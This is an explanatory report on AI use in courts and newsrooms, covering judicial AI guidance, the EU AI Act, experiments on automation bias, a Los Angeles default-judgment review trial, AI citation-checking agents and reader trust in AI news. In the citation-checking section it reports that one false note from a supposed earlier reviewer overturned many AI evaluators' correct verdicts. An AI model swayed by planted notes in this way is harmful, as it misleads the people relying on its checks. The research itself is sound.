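The American guidance went out to all federal courts on 31 July 2025, eight days after Neals and Wingate withdrew their rulings. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that the guidance warns against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It also recommends extreme caution on new legal questions and independent checks of all AI output. It recommends only that users consider whether and to whom to disclose their use of AI.

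The guidance offers suggestions until permanent policies replace them. A judge who ignores it doesn't break a binding rule, though the general duties of judicial conduct still apply. Both judges already had review procedures that would have met its standard of verification, but no one followed them.

Under the guidance for England and Wales, judges, tribunal members and their support staff should not put private information into public chatbots, and should check anything AI produces before relying on it. They may use AI to summarise text and do administrative work, but the guidance doesn't recommend it for finding new legal information or for legal analysis. This would rule out the use that caused the trouble in New Jersey.

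English judges generally don't have to disclose the research or preparation behind a judgment, and the guidance treats AI the same way. One argument for this approach is that judges are personally responsible for their judgments and don't list every textbook or assistant they consult. But AI can produce fictitious cases, which textbooks rarely contain, and a party who knew the judge had used AI would have a reason to check. The body that investigates complaints about judges deals with personal conduct, so a party who thinks a ruling is wrong still has to appeal.

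The EU AI Act is binding law, and it regulates the systems as well as the people using them. It classes a system as high-risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Systems for alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, can also be high-risk. The Act's explanatory text excludes purely ancillary work that doesn't affect individual cases, such as removing names from judgments or handling messages between staff. A separate exemption covers some narrow procedural or preparatory tasks.

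The line between ancillary tasks and deciding a case may be hard to draw in practice. A summary of a case file that leaves out the defendant's best argument can influence the ruling, so summarising would be hard to call ancillary, even though it seems like preparation.

Makers of a high-risk system must control its risks, document how it works, ensure it is suitably accurate and design it so that people can oversee it. Courts that use one must assign trained people to supervise it, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when it is used to help make decisions about them. Anyone whose rights are significantly affected by a decision can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. These rules come much closer to a right to disclosure than either set of judicial guidance does.

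General chatbots may be a gap in the Act, because it classifies systems by their intended purpose. If an intern asks ChatGPT for precedents, its maker could argue that it never offered the product for judicial research. The Act can transfer the maker's duties to someone who gives a general system a high-risk purpose, so a court that formally adopted ChatGPT for this work might take on those duties. It is much less clear what would happen after one unauthorised search.

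National market surveillance authorities will enforce these duties. For systems used in courts, this role falls to data protection regulators by default. They may investigate a system and order its maker to fix it, but they must not interfere with judges' independence or judicial work. They therefore can't overturn a ruling, and the affected party still has to appeal. Each country decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

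The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. For the 16 months in between, a party in an EU court has to rely on national procedure, data protection law and the general right to a fair trial.

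## Do professionals catch the errors when they check AI output?

The rules for judges and their staff, and most newsroom policies, depend on someone checking what the AI system wrote. The best evidence on whether such checks work comes from a 2026 trial of court review, in which participants caught most of an AI assistant's mistakes but accepted some that they would probably have avoided working without it. There is much less evidence on journalists.

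Newsrooms nevertheless put a lot of trust in checking. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026), a study of four Norwegian newsrooms around the 2025 election, found that all four require a human to approve AI-generated content before publication, with any exception clearly marked. The AI manager at the broadcaster TV2 was confident that good journalists would spot faulty AI copy. Managers at the newspapers Dagbladet and VG said their organisations needed to become more tolerant of AI errors.

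### How researchers measure over-reliance

Counting how often people accept wrong advice exaggerates the harm it does, because some of them would have made the same mistake alone. Researchers therefore need a second group that judges the same items without the advice. Suppose an assistant gives 100 wrong recommendations. Reviewers who see them accept 40, while reviewers working alone get 25 of the same items wrong:

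over-reliance = 40% − 25% = 15 percentage points

Appropriate reliance is the matching gain on correct advice. Suppose the assistant also gives 900 correct recommendations. If aided reviewers get 95% of those items right and unaided reviewers 88%, the gain is 7 points. The overall effect depends on how often the assistant is right:

change in accuracy = (90% × 7) − (10% × 15) = 4.8 percentage points

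An AI assistant can therefore make reviewers more accurate overall while leading them into errors they would not have made without it. The people harmed by those errors may not be the ones who benefit from the improved accuracy.

Another method compares each person's judgement before and after they receive advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), military cadets and members of the public decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) used a similar method with pathologists. It counted automation bias only when wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement, and put the frequency at about 7%. The AI system still improved the pathologists' overall performance.

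This method shows who changed their mind. But a lawyer or editor usually sees the AI draft before forming a view, so the results may not apply to ordinary work.

### What a court missed without AI

A court can enter a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review up to 30,000 requests for default judgment a year in debt collection cases. The court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each request and must check more than a dozen legal requirements in that time. Defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases, so usually no defendant is there to point out a defect in the request.

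*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which a company that had bought a debt won a default judgment. In 4% of them, the court should have refused judgment altogether, for example because the claim was too old or essential evidence was missing. In 10%, the amount requested didn't match the complaint and the court should have reduced it. In 32%, the court should have required the company to correct its papers before granting judgment.

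Law students did the audit using written guidelines, spending an average of 14.1 minutes per case. Three students reviewed each case independently, and the researchers took the majority view. The students agreed least often about the date of last payment and the time limit for suing, where the agreement rate was still 88%.

With only 188 cases, the true share that the court should have refused could be between about 2% and 8%. At 4%, a court with 30,000 requests a year would wrongly grant about 1,200 of them. Humans made these errors, so the court needs to know whether reviewers with an AI assistant would make fewer.

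### The Los Angeles trial

The researchers built an assistant on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. For each requirement, the software searches the case file, which averages 55 pages, and retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant. The model picks out quotations and tables from those pages. The software looks for each one in the original document, discards any it can't find, and replaces the rest with text copied from the file. The model then writes a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and links to the highlighted passages.

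This design makes it hard for an invented quotation to reach the reviewer, but the system can still retrieve the wrong pages or misinterpret relevant ones.

Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and were then randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, averaged across requirements, and took 25.9% less time. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

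| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and statute of limitations | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Consistency between request and complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average of all seven requirements | 88% | 93% | 94% |

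The last row includes two easy requirements on which everyone scored at least 95%. Most of the improvement came from the assistant, since the students added only about one point to its own average, and that could be due to chance.

The students' contribution looks small partly because they overruled good advice as well as bad. On the statute of limitations, the legal time limit for suing, the assistant was right 87% of the time. The accuracy of students using it was therefore:

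87% × share of right recommendations accepted + 13% × share of wrong ones caught = 88%

Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. If the students caught 60% of the mistakes on this requirement, they must also have rejected about 8% of the correct recommendations. In the 204 reviews that the researchers compared, the students would have corrected about 16 mistakes and introduced about 14 new ones.

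When checking whether the request matched the complaint, students using the assistant scored 91%. The assistant alone scored 93%, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. But they were better than unaided students at noticing excessive requests, the kind of error that costs defendants money. Aided students noticed 17 of 18, compared with 11 of 18 for unaided students. According to the paper, this difference comes from only one or two cases, presumably because several students reviewed the same file, so it is weak evidence.

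The trial did find over-reliance. For most requirements, some students accepted a wrong recommendation on an item that unaided students had judged correctly. This happened only a few times per requirement, and the gains from correct advice outweighed the losses. However, the assistant was right 98% of the time on sworn declarations. At that rate it makes only about four mistakes in 204 reviews, which is too few to estimate how often people would catch them.

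Defective cases were also scarce. Eleven reviews concerned a case that the court should have refused outright. Unaided students correctly rejected it in eight of them and aided students in nine. Much of the measured gain in accuracy came from accepting valid claims. The published figures imply that on the statute of limitations, unaided students wrongly rejected about 42 valid items and missed three defects, while aided students wrongly rejected 23 and missed one. Fewer false rejections mainly benefit the companies collecting the debts.

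When a student ran out of time, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. Most requirements were satisfied, so this usually turned a blank into a correct answer. If the unaided students left more blanks, the rule made the assistant look less useful on valid cases and more useful on defective ones, where a defect the student hadn't looked at counted as missed.

The time savings are also hard to apply to the court. A saving of 12.8 seconds, or 25.9%, implies that students spent about 49 seconds on each requirement without the assistant and 37 with it, or 5.8 and 4.3 minutes for seven requirements. Even with the assistant, the students took slightly longer than the court's attorneys normally take without it, though the attorneys have far more practice.

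All the students worked through an explicit checklist, which isn't the court's standard procedure. This may help explain why even the students without AI were much stricter than the court. Among the cases sampled because someone had requested a default judgment, the researchers found six that the court should have refused, but it refused none. The students also had more time than court staff and knew they were in a study, so the checklist may explain only part of the difference. A trial with one group using a checklist but no AI, and another using neither, would separate the checklist's effect from the assistant's.

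The students used the assistant for only a few hours. Someone who sees hundreds of correct recommendations might stop opening the highlighted passages, or might learn which recommendations to distrust. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court, which should show whether either happens.

### Legal drafting

Other trials have tested AI on a wider range of legal work, but most measure the quality of the finished document, which shows only indirectly whether people caught the system's mistakes.

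In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two tools from 2024. One was o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, and the other was Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 law students each did six tasks, such as writing to a client or analysing a complaint, with two done without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks.

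An earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that some of the work students submitted after using o1-preview still contained hallucinations, which shows that people can leave a model's inventions in a finished document even when they have time to revise. Students using Vincent had about as many hallucinations in their work as students without AI, which suggests that the choice of tool affects how much is left for the person to catch.

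In a newer trial at the University of Minnesota, Nicholas Bednar and colleagues tested about 100 law students. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI use improved their overall performance by nearly 60%, and that using it early didn't reduce their later understanding of the law. But TaxProf Blog notes that early AI use tended to improve weak first drafts and make the best ones worse. If strong writers accepted changes that weakened their work, that would also be over-reliance, and a check for false citations wouldn't detect it.

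### Judges and risk scores

Judges have had access to risk scores for much longer than to language models, and researchers have studied the scores in real cases. The first randomised field trial covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment followed them 70% of the time, and their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from the control group's, according to a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

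Judges who follow a recommendation 70% of the time may rely on it less often than that, because they might have made some of the same decisions without it. If they would have agreed with the score in 65% of cases without seeing it, the score influenced only a few decisions. The null result could also mean that the score improved some decisions and worsened about as many others.

Whether overriding the scores helped depended on the judge. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used information it didn't have, such as aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct.

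Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence so far doesn't suggest over-reliance. In Virginia, the influence of risk scores on sentencing declined over time, which counts against the theory that judges gradually stop thinking for themselves. But a risk score is only a number or category that the judge must fit into her own reasoning. A language model can also supply the reasoning, written in the style of a judgment, so ignoring its advice takes more work.

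A reviewer may also follow advice selectively. In a public-administration experiment, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. In a second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow advice that predicted poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, with no significant difference between algorithmic and human advice.

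Selective adherence means that a fair system can still lead to unfair decisions. In Los Angeles, replacing defendants' names with ones suggesting a different race or gender changed the assistant's accuracy by less than one percentage point. But this tested only the recommendations, not whether reviewers would accept a recommendation against one defendant more readily than the same recommendation against another.

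### Is automation bias mainly a laboratory effect?

Many experiments on automation bias use people who have no training in the task and nothing to lose by getting it wrong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real work, as they did in all four studies that found none.

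This is a good reason not to apply a rate from online workers to judges. But experts in a study usually know that someone is testing their judgement, and they may have fewer distractions than at work. The lawyers who filed false citations did so despite their training, their professional duty to check and the risk of losing their licence.

The most direct experiment on journalists is very small. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) had professional journalists use AI to turn articles into scripts for short news videos. An editor later found six major and eight minor errors. The AI tool had introduced four of the major errors and five of the minor ones, and the journalists hadn't caught them before filming. In one script, a character offered to train "railings". The journalist had assumed the phrase was real and explained, "The AI said it; I thought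 it was a thing."

These figures come from only a few scripts by two journalists, and many of the errors concerned style, length or empty dialogue. To calculate over-reliance, the researchers would also need to know how many AI errors the journalists caught and how many errors they would have made alone. Nobody seems to have run an experiment like the Los Angeles one on working editors, though it would be fairly cheap. It would need two groups of editors, a set of AI-written stories with known errors, and the notes and recordings used for those stories.

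### Why people miss errors

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so required extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Checking a legal quotation can also take extra work, such as finding the case and reading several pages of it, whereas accepting the quotation takes almost none.

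Time pressure makes it harder to put in that effort. A research attorney in Los Angeles with four minutes for a dozen requirements has at most 20 seconds for each. Liu and colleagues report that lawyers in several American cases have told judges they didn't have time to check AI-generated citations. The evidence from pathology is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make the pathologists' automation bias more frequent, but it may have made the resulting errors more severe. The sample included few cases of automation bias, so the study could have missed an effect on frequency.

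Rare errors give people little reason to keep checking. If a model fabricates 1.23% of its citations, as the best GPT-4o release did, a lawyer who checks 50 citations has the following chance of finding nothing wrong, assuming the errors are independent:

(1 − 0.0123)⁵⁰ ≈ 54%

A lawyer who has never met a fabricated citation might reasonably conclude that the tool is safe, stop checking, and then file the next fabricated case. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had met fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. Bad experiences may have made these students more careful, but students who check more will also find more fabrications.

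Fluent explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. Worledge and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which free-form explanations increased over-reliance, and another study showing that a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. A model's stated confidence is not a reliable guide either. In John and colleagues' tests of Indian law, Meta AI's stated confidence averaged 9.1 out of 10, but its "high-confidence error rate" was 31.7%.

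A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* said that misgrounded citations can look plausible. For example, a Westlaw or Lexis AI tool asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity might answer that the courts are split and cite a real case that doesn't support the answer.

Sometimes people accept AI output even when they have evidence that it is wrong. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) describes a Turkish enforcement office that relied on a model's rent calculation even though it already had undisputed documents that contradicted it.

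### Designing a better review

The most promising design shows reviewers where to look in the source. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of AI help for reading legal complaints. The experiment involved 206 law students, according to Worledge and colleagues. Highlighting the relevant passages cut the time the students needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlights direct readers to the original wording, whereas readers who want to check a summary have to find the passage themselves.

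Highlights can't reveal an omission, though, because they mark what the system found. A reviewer who opens each highlighted passage may confirm every claim and still miss a qualification ten pages later. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) therefore proposes a tool that compares a summary with the facts in the testimony and flags unsupported claims and missing facts. Such a tool is useful only if its list of facts is complete.

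Checklists make reviewers consider each point separately, instead of asking whether the whole document seems right. They work best for requirements that someone can state in advance, such as a signed declaration or a quotation that matches the recording. A newsroom could have a reporter check each name, number and quotation against her notes. But no checklist can cover every error. The Liberty Times reporter would have needed to know that a transcript could contain an event that never happened before adding a check for it.

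Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer gives the reviewer something to compare it with. This also protected the Colombian judge's ruling, since he had decided the case before consulting ChatGPT. Forming a view first probably makes people more alert to disagreement, but the pathologists did so and still sometimes abandoned a correct view. It also takes up much of the time that AI is supposed to save. It therefore makes more sense for the few decisions where an error would do serious harm, such as whether a defendant's claim to liberty has merit, than for details such as the date on a form.

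Institutions also need to know how well their own reviewers perform. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that lawyers can't judge how far to rely on a tool without evidence about how often it fails, how badly, and how easy its failures are to detect. Courts have mostly prescribed a process instead, such as "careful, independent review". A newsroom or law firm could get the missing evidence by planting known errors in a sample of drafts and measuring the share that its reviewers catch. It would need to remove the planted errors before publication or filing.

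### Can software check the citations?

Software could take over some of the checking. Liu and colleagues tested AI agents as citation checkers on 1,000 excerpts from American legal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before language models were in common use. They planted errors in half of the excerpts and added 300 model-written descriptions of real cases. The agents could take up to 30 steps to search a free case database and the web, read opinions and record which citations they had confirmed.

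| Checker | Share of errors found | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5 without search | 58% | 37% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 67% | 17% |

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming and similar work, used a different search setup from the other agents, so the comparison isn't purely between models. GPT-5 found more errors but raised many more false alarms.

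With search, GPT-5 found 95% of the altered quotations, even though the researchers had replaced only one or two words with synonyms. People often miss this type of error because the altered sentence still makes sense. It also found 83% of the misrepresented cases. GPT-5 did worst on wrong page numbers, finding 53%, partly because free databases often lack the official ones.

Many false alarms involved correct citations that a search of the free database didn't return. Of the 132 such citations in the test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A self-represented litigant who relied on such a tool might delete a good precedent because it appears only in a commercial database.

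Checkers would probably give a higher proportion of false alarms on real briefs, where errors are rarer. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contained one. If each warning concerns a single citation, the published results imply that Claude Code wrongly flagged about 6% of good citations and GPT-5 about 40%. In a brief with 100 citations, five of them false, the expected results would be:

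Claude Code: 5 × 0.63 ≈ 3 errors found, 95 × 0.06 ≈ 6 false alarms

GPT-5: 5 × 0.84 ≈ 4 errors found, 95 × 0.40 = 38 false alarms

With Claude Code, the lawyer would look up nine warnings, which is much quicker than checking 100 citations, but would miss about two false ones. With GPT-5, the lawyer would look up 42 warnings and still miss about one. These checkers are therefore a useful extra screen for a court clerk or an opposing lawyer, but they aren't accurate enough to replace the check a lawyer must make before signing. AI checkers can also be swayed by other people's opinions. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found that one false note from a supposed earlier reviewer overturned up to 40% of AI evaluators' correct verdicts on computer tasks.

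### When checking costs more than it saves

Delegation saves time only if:

time to prompt + time to check everything + time to correct < time to do the work without AI

Suppose a lawyer needs two hours to write a section of a brief herself. Prompting an AI system takes 15 minutes, and opening, reading and comparing each cited case takes five. Ignoring corrections, she breaks even at:

(120 − 15) / 5 = 21 citations

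A draft with 30 citations would take her 165 minutes, 45 minutes longer than writing the section herself. Newer models tend to put more citations in each draft, so they can increase the checking time even when they write faster. A self-represented litigant who needs 15 minutes to track down each case would lose time on any draft with more than seven citations, though he might not be able to write the section without AI.

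The Los Angeles results fit this condition. Finding the date of a debtor's last payment can mean searching many pages, while confirming a highlighted date takes seconds. The assistant cut the time for that requirement by 34%. Reviewers already knew roughly where to look for evidence that the debtor had agreed to the debt, so the assistant cut the time for that check by only 7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

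Summaries are harder to delegate if omissions matter. To be certain that a summary of a 300-page deposition leaves out nothing important, a lawyer has to read all 300 pages, so AI saves her only the time it takes to write the summary. She can instead accept some risk and check only the passages the summary cites. That may be sensible for an internal memo for deciding what to read next, but it's much riskier for a brief that tells an appeal court what the witnesses said.

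Partial checking almost always looks efficient to the person doing it. If the lawyer with 30 citations checks only ten at random, she finishes in 65 minutes and saves nearly an hour. But if the draft contains one fabricated case, it has a two-in-three chance of reaching the court, where finding it would take up other people's time.

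## Do readers notice the errors, and whom do they blame?

If an AI error gets past the editor, only readers are left to catch it, and they usually lack the newsroom's notes and recordings. A chatbot's answer has no editor. Survey questions tend to be about "trust", which combines whether readers recognise AI writing, whether they notice a false statement, and whether they act on what they read. A reader may, for example, guess correctly that a model wrote a story and still believe a wrong date in it.

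### How many people get news from chatbots?

About 10% of people use an AI chatbot for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% of people call a chatbot their main source of news. The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Growth came mainly from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe, while Press Gazette reports that use for news is not rising in the UK and US.

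The most common use, by 42% of users, is asking the chatbot a follow-up question about the news. About a third get the latest news from it, and a third ask it whether a news source is reliable.

People also come across AI summaries without looking for them. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that about 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. Google doesn't show these summaries for some news queries, especially on breaking stories, but does show them for background questions about the news.

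### Can readers tell that AI wrote a story?

Most readers can't tell AI-written news from human-written news. In the largest recent test on news, *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments of news fragments on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". Ratings of AI-written and human-written text differed by only 0.04 standard deviations. The test is weaker than it looks because the AI text came from six older models, including GPT-4o.

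But about 98% of the fragments were AI-written. If the judgments followed the same split, only about 46 concerned human writing, and the margin of error on the difference would be:

1.96 × √(1/46 + 1/2,272) ≈ 0.29 standard deviations

The test could therefore have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart. The paper's numbers are also inconsistent, since the five or more judgments it reports per participant would total more than 5,000.

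*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people identified AI-written personal profiles with 50–52% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. In another study, training raised accuracy to only about 55%. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) covers a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

Practice with the tools seems to help more than training. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that frequent users detect AI-written articles accurately, even when the model has been given a list of the usual signs of AI writing and told to avoid them. Frequent users are becoming more common, so the average reader may get better at detection, but a reader who has never used ChatGPT probably can't do much better than guess.

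Recognising AI text would help readers avoid errors only up to a point. Russell and colleagues checked 100 newspaper articles that their detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41% of the AI articles and 5% of the human ones. In their audit, 5.2% of articles were AI-generated and 90.9% human-written. If the error rates held throughout, 1,000 articles would include:

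AI-generated: 52 × 0.41 ≈ 21 with a hallucinated claim

Human-written: 909 × 0.05 ≈ 45 with a hallucinated claim

A reader who spotted and rejected every AI-generated article would avoid 21 faulty ones, but would also reject 31 in which the checkers found no hallucination and would still read 45 faulty articles written by people.

### How often do readers check the source?

Opening the source is a more reliable way to find an error, but readers rarely do it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ten questions on a site running GPT-4. About two-thirds of them saw citations, some of which were links picked at random from other people's questions. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants,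 a task that should have encouraged them to check the sources.

| Study | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Hovering over a citation to see its address | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Hovering over or clicking a reference | For ChatGPT, about 22% hovering and 12% clicking |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Clicking a source cited in an AI Overview | About 1% of visits |
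| Reuters Institute | Saying that one "always or often" clicks through | 42% of people who use chatbots for news |

The 1% is the only figure in the table from people's ordinary browsing, but it covers all Google searches, including ones like how long to boil an egg, where people have little reason to open a source. The researchers also collected the result pages in April, after the searches, so some people may have seen a different page.

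GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quotes the 42% from the Reuters Institute's report. The same survey also gives a figure of 4%, which is the share of all respondents in 27 markets, most of whom don't use chatbots for news. About 9% do, and 4/9 is 44%, so the two figures roughly agree. Both are self-reported, and people probably overstate how often they check. But those who click through from a chatbot are more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they want to verify the news.

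Citations can make readers trust AI answers more even when they don't open them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed a representative sample of 4,927 Americans AI answers on subjects such as gun control and inflation. Adding reference links raised trust, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, readers trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but still more than answers with none. Readers who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because sceptical people check more or because checking revealed irrelevant links.

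A low rate of checking matters less for a published story than for a chatbot's answer. If each reader has a 1% chance of checking, the chance that at least one of 1,000 readers does so is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ > 99.9%

A reader who notices an error in a news article can alert everyone else, as one did on Bluesky by questioning the New York Times's Poilievre quotation. A chatbot's answer usually has only one reader, so the chance that someone notices an error in it stays at 1%.

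### Do wrong answers change people's minds?

The clearest evidence of automation bias among ordinary users comes from reasoning puzzles rather than news. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on science, logic and probability. Participants then discussed five of them with an assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the early conversations, the assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

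When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had given only good advice later persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had given only bad advice 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance, so participants who had received only bad advice were no more sceptical than those who had received only good advice.

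These questions were unusually hard. In a trial run, students choosing between two options got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants were also told not to look anything up. A reader who knows the subject, or can search for a name, should be harder to mislead. But news readers rarely get the kind of feedback that changed the results in the experiment. Maier found that newspapers corrected fewer than 2% of factually wrong stories, which suggests that most readers never learn which ones misled them.

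An experiment with news headlines had a similar result. He, Horne and Nevo (2026, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*) asked 705 Americans to rate their trust in political headlines, question a GPT-5.1 chatbot about them, and rate them again. The chatbot searched left-leaning or right-leaning outlets and nearly always cited sources, which participants could inspect. Correct verdicts moved trust in the right direction, even among people with opposing politics, but wrong and inconclusive verdicts also changed trust significantly.

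AI summaries influence opinions on public issues too. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search pages with or without a summary. Those who saw one moved towards its position in their attitudes, policy support and stated intentions. Attitudes shifted more when the summary was at the top of the page, where search engines normally put it.

That experiment recorded only intentions, which nobody had to act on. The browsing data hint at real behaviour. People ended their session after 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the length and form of the query. Many people may have accepted the summary and stopped looking, though others may have given up or needed nothing more.

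None of these experiments measures over-reliance on AI-written news containing the errors that assistants typically make. That would require giving one group real AI summaries with errors and working links, giving another only the original articles, and testing what both groups believed afterwards. The error rate would also matter. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), only 2.5% of the sentences in an average summary contradicted the article, so even a careful reader who checked would often find no contradiction.

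### Do labels help?

AI labels reduce belief in a story, but little evidence suggests that they help readers find its errors. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports one of the best experiments, with a random sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Everyone read an article about universal basic income on a page designed to look like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it.

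The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of its range. It also made people less interested in the policy, but had no significant effect on their support for it or their concern about misinformation. The effect on perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. Some of the distrust may therefore come from unfamiliarity and could have faded since 2024.

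Accurate stories also lose trust when they are labelled "AI-generated". *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. The researchers thought readers took the label to mean that no human had supervised the work. In another study, readers found labelled articles less trustworthy even though they rated them as accurate and fair.

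To improve error detection, a label would have to widen the gap between belief in true and false stories:

discernment = average belief in true stories − average belief in false stories

Suppose readers rate true stories at 3.6 out of 5 and false ones at 2.8. If a label lowers both ratings by 0.163, the gap between them is still 0.8. Readers believe both kinds of story less, but they are no better at telling which are false.

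Labels saying who wrote a text can also distract readers from its content. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants judged the reasoning in comments on news stories. Labels attributed the comments to humans, AI or both, and affected participants' judgments, although humans had written all the comments with AI help.

There is still a case for labels, because readers can't investigate every story and can reasonably be warier of a category with more errors. If 41% of AI-generated newspaper articles contain a hallucination and 5% of human ones do, a drop of 4% of the scale looks too small. But those AI-generated articles came mostly from papers that disclosed nothing, and it would be unfair to apply that figure to a newsroom that checks its AI copy carefully.

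Labelling also puts honest outlets at a disadvantage. Russell and colleagues found that newspapers rarely disclose their use of AI, so a newspaper that labels its AI stories loses some trust that its silent competitors keep. Readers may even assume that a person wrote any story without a label. A label that said what the AI did and which editor checked it would be more useful than "AI-generated", because it would help readers judge the risk of error.

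### Why do people use something they say they distrust?

Only 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time, according to the Reuters Institute. But 44% of those who use chatbots for news trust it, compared with 17% of those who don't. Because non-users are about nine-tenths of the sample, they determine most of the average:

0.10 × 44% + 0.90 × 17% ≈ 20%

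Much of the apparent conflict is therefore between different people. Some of it remains, because more than half of the users didn't say they trusted the news they got. But 39% of users say a chatbot is faster than other ways of getting news, and someone who wants a quick outline may not need to trust every detail.

People may also misjudge how much AI influences them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 Americans product descriptions, customer reviews and AI summaries of the reviews. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful, yet the summaries sometimes influenced their opinions more, particularly when they saw the summary first. When the two conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews overall. Judging products is quite different from forming views on the news, but people who search for news online also tend to see the summary before the articles.

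General distrust of AI may also have little effect on how people treat a particular answer. Li and Aral's participants trusted information less when it was presented as an AI result than as ordinary search results, although this difference did not hold up in one of the paper's statistical checks. In a conversation, people can instead favour AI. Jones and colleagues found that people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, in an experiment where participants learned the right answers. An assistant that explains its answer and responds to objections may persuade someone who says in a survey that she distrusts AI.

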